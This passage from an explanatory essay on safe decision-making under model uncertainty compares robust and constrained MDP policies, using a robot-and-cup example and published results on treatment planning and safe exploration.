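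The choice changes if the planner measures gains over no treatment instead of total years. The heart associations' model then gives the worst case, and the planner chooses the policy that is best under that model. If the planner minimizes the largest regret instead, the compromise is the best of the three policies. Each way of measuring return therefore leads to a different policy. A bound on the probability of harm avoids this problem if everyone agrees on what counts as harm.

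Steimle also studied when women should start statins, using 30 models of how cholesterol changes over time. The policy for the rectangular set started treatment earlier and raised doses more readily than the others. When the models disagreed more, the rectangular policy's largest regret was 102.3 quality-adjusted years per 1,000 women, against 27.5 for the blended model's policy. The blended model's policy did better in all 30 models, so the rectangular policy's conservatism made outcomes worse without giving any protection.

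Steimle chose the side effects and the value of a life year to make the disagreement matter, so these figures show what can happen but don't estimate how often it does. They still support Denton's warning about models that let each transition probability vary independently within an interval.

### Return and violations

If a study reports only return, readers can't tell whether caution prevented any breaches. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) reports both return and safety cost for a simulated cart that balances a pole. The researchers added random noise to the state after each action and set a cost limit of 200.

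A constrained method that made no allowance for model error had a return of 495 and a cost of 295. Robust CRPO, which guards against model error, had a return of 488 and a cost of 213. Tightening the requirement in this way removed most of the excess cost and reduced the return by about 1.4%, but the cost was still slightly over the limit. Only the paper's own robust methods met the limit, and their returns were close to the best possible.

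Caution can reduce reward far more when the rewarding actions are also the dangerous ones. In Ganguly and Ghosh's River-swim test, one method that broke the limit earned more than twice as much reward as the only method that kept to it. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives a similar example with an agent exploring a map. At the strictest safety level, the agent avoided the east, where the rewards for exploring were much higher, but it went there at a lower level.

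### Ways to lower the cost

Randomising the choice of action raises the return for the box from 6 to 7.25 under the per-model constraint. The gain is largest when different actions are risky in different models. But randomising hardly helped in Meraklı and Küçükyavuz's blood centre problem.

Remembering earlier events can also help, but the gains were small on random problems that lasted only a few steps and had no safety bound. On 120 tiny problems, Steimle found that memory raised the weighted return by less than 0.1% on average and less than 2% on any one problem. On 2,800 larger ones, the gain could not have exceeded 0.46% on average or 5.01% on any one problem. Memory helped Ganguly and Ghosh's inspection robot much more, because the robot needed it to meet its safety requirement without giving up half its reward.

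A planner can sometimes raise return without weakening the worst case. Several policies may share the best worst-case return but perform differently in other models. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) chooses among them by their return in the most favourable model. Under the paper's conditions on the uncertainty set, any policy that beats the chosen one in some model does worse in another.

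#### Looking before acting

Evidence can remove the conflict that makes a remedy expensive. Suppose the robot can look into the cup safely and reliably, then use A if the cup is empty and C if it is full. The harm probability of this policy is 0.01 in model 1, 0.02 in model 2 and 0.04 in the human's model, so it meets every bound. It earns 10 if either of the engineers' models is right and 6 if the human is. (B would earn more than C when the cup is full, but it would be unsafe if the stand were loose as well.)

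The robot's look at the cup has to be accurate. If the robot mistakes a full cup for an empty one with probability q, its harm probability in the human's model is 0.60q + 0.04(1 − q), which stays within 0.05 only if q is at most about 1.8%. Mistaking an empty cup for a full one lowers the return but doesn't break the bound.

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, the agent at first treats a move to the south-east as unsafe, then revises this after seeing more of the map. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes an agent that starts from a set of states known to be safe and tries only actions it has good reason to consider safe. With high probability, it explores everything it can safely reach and never breaks the safety constraint. The method relies on safety varying regularly between similar states, so that evidence about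 one applies to others.

Testing can also be too conservative. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) finds a trade-off between the number of test rounds and the chance of wrongly discarding safe options. An operator who shortens testing to save time may end up with a smaller safe set than necessary.

#### Asking the human

The person beside the robot may already have the evidence, and asking them takes fewer resources than adding a sensor. The robot could ask whether the person saw someone fill the cup or only assumed it. It makes sense to start with the belief that restricts the robot most. For the box, that is the person's belief about the cup, so asking about it is more useful than inspecting the stand.

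An answer that confirms the danger is just as useful as one that rules it out, so the robot should not keep asking until it gets permission to use A.

#### Different bounds for different models

A single bound for all models may be stricter than the operator needs. If a fall from the loose stand at B would only dent a box, while an accident at A could electrocute someone, the operator might allow a probability of 0.08 in model 2 and keep 0.05 in the human's model. B then meets both bounds, and the return rises from 6 to 8, or to 8.07 with random choice.

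The reason for loosening a bound should be the severity of the harm or the consent of the people at risk. Loosening it as a model's weight falls would bring back the original problem. For example, a bound of d divided by the weight would let the robot use A.

### When no policy meets every bound

If the operator lowers the bound for the box to 0.03, no location or mixture passes. The planner can then look for the policy with the smallest largest breach. It finds the lowest number t for which some policy satisfies

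hⱼ ≤ d + t in every model j.

This adds only one unknown to the linear programme. The best mixture is the mix of B and C that passed at a bound of 0.037, with a t of 0.00625. The best single location is C, with a t of 0.01.

The method fails if one model predicts disaster whatever the robot does. Suppose the bound is again 0.05 and the list includes the model of the visitor, who expects the floor to collapse. The largest breach is then 0.95 at all three locations, so they tie, and a planner that breaks the tie by return chooses A.

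Comparing the next-largest breach solves this, because the visitor's model then no longer obscures the differences among the other models. That breach is 0.55 at A and 0.03 at B, and C has none outside the visitor's model, so the planner chooses C.

The operator should decide whether to accept even a small breach of the safety bound before the robot acts. If no policy meets the bound in every model, the planner can report this, list the models in which the bound fails, and propose the least bad option. The options should include doing nothing, with its own probability of harm, because leaving a patient untreated or a box in a doorway can also be dangerous.

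### Choosing a remedy

The per-model constraint is a sensible place to start when there are only a handful of models. The planner can check every harm probability, see which bound reduces the return most and investigate that one. With hundreds of sampled models, a few extreme ones can leave no policy feasible. It is then more practical to cap the total weight of the models that breach the bound, or to constrain the average harm probability over the worst share of models. The average is usually easier to compute, and it also responds to the size of a breach. If the planner has ranges for the parameters instead of a list of models, a worst-case constraint over those ranges needs no weights, but the set of allowed values should preserve the links between parameters.

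The averaged constraint gives up the least return, and the case for it is stronger when the weights are trustworthy, which means they should come from evidence about the hazard itself. If the evidence is good but the starting weights are rough, a worst-case constraint over plausible models is a reasonable compromise, provided that those models probably include the true one. Weights that reflect people's rank or bargaining power shouldn't decide whose safety counts.

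The most direct way to protect one person's model is to set a separate bound in that model. For the box with a single location, this lowers the return by 2 units, compared with 4 for a bound in every model. The operator can still cap the weight of the other models that breach the bound, so the visitor has no veto.

It also matters whether anyone can undo the harm. If the robot drops a box of towels, someone can pick them up, and the accident provides evidence about which model is right. An operator might accept an average or a loose cap there and tighten it later. Nobody can undo a fatal electric shock. For harm like that, the bound should hold in every model that someone has good reason to believe, and the robot should check the cup before it moves. A single safe location is then better than a random draw that might select A. If no location meets the bound, the robot should leave the box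 where it is and ask for help, as long as waiting is safe.
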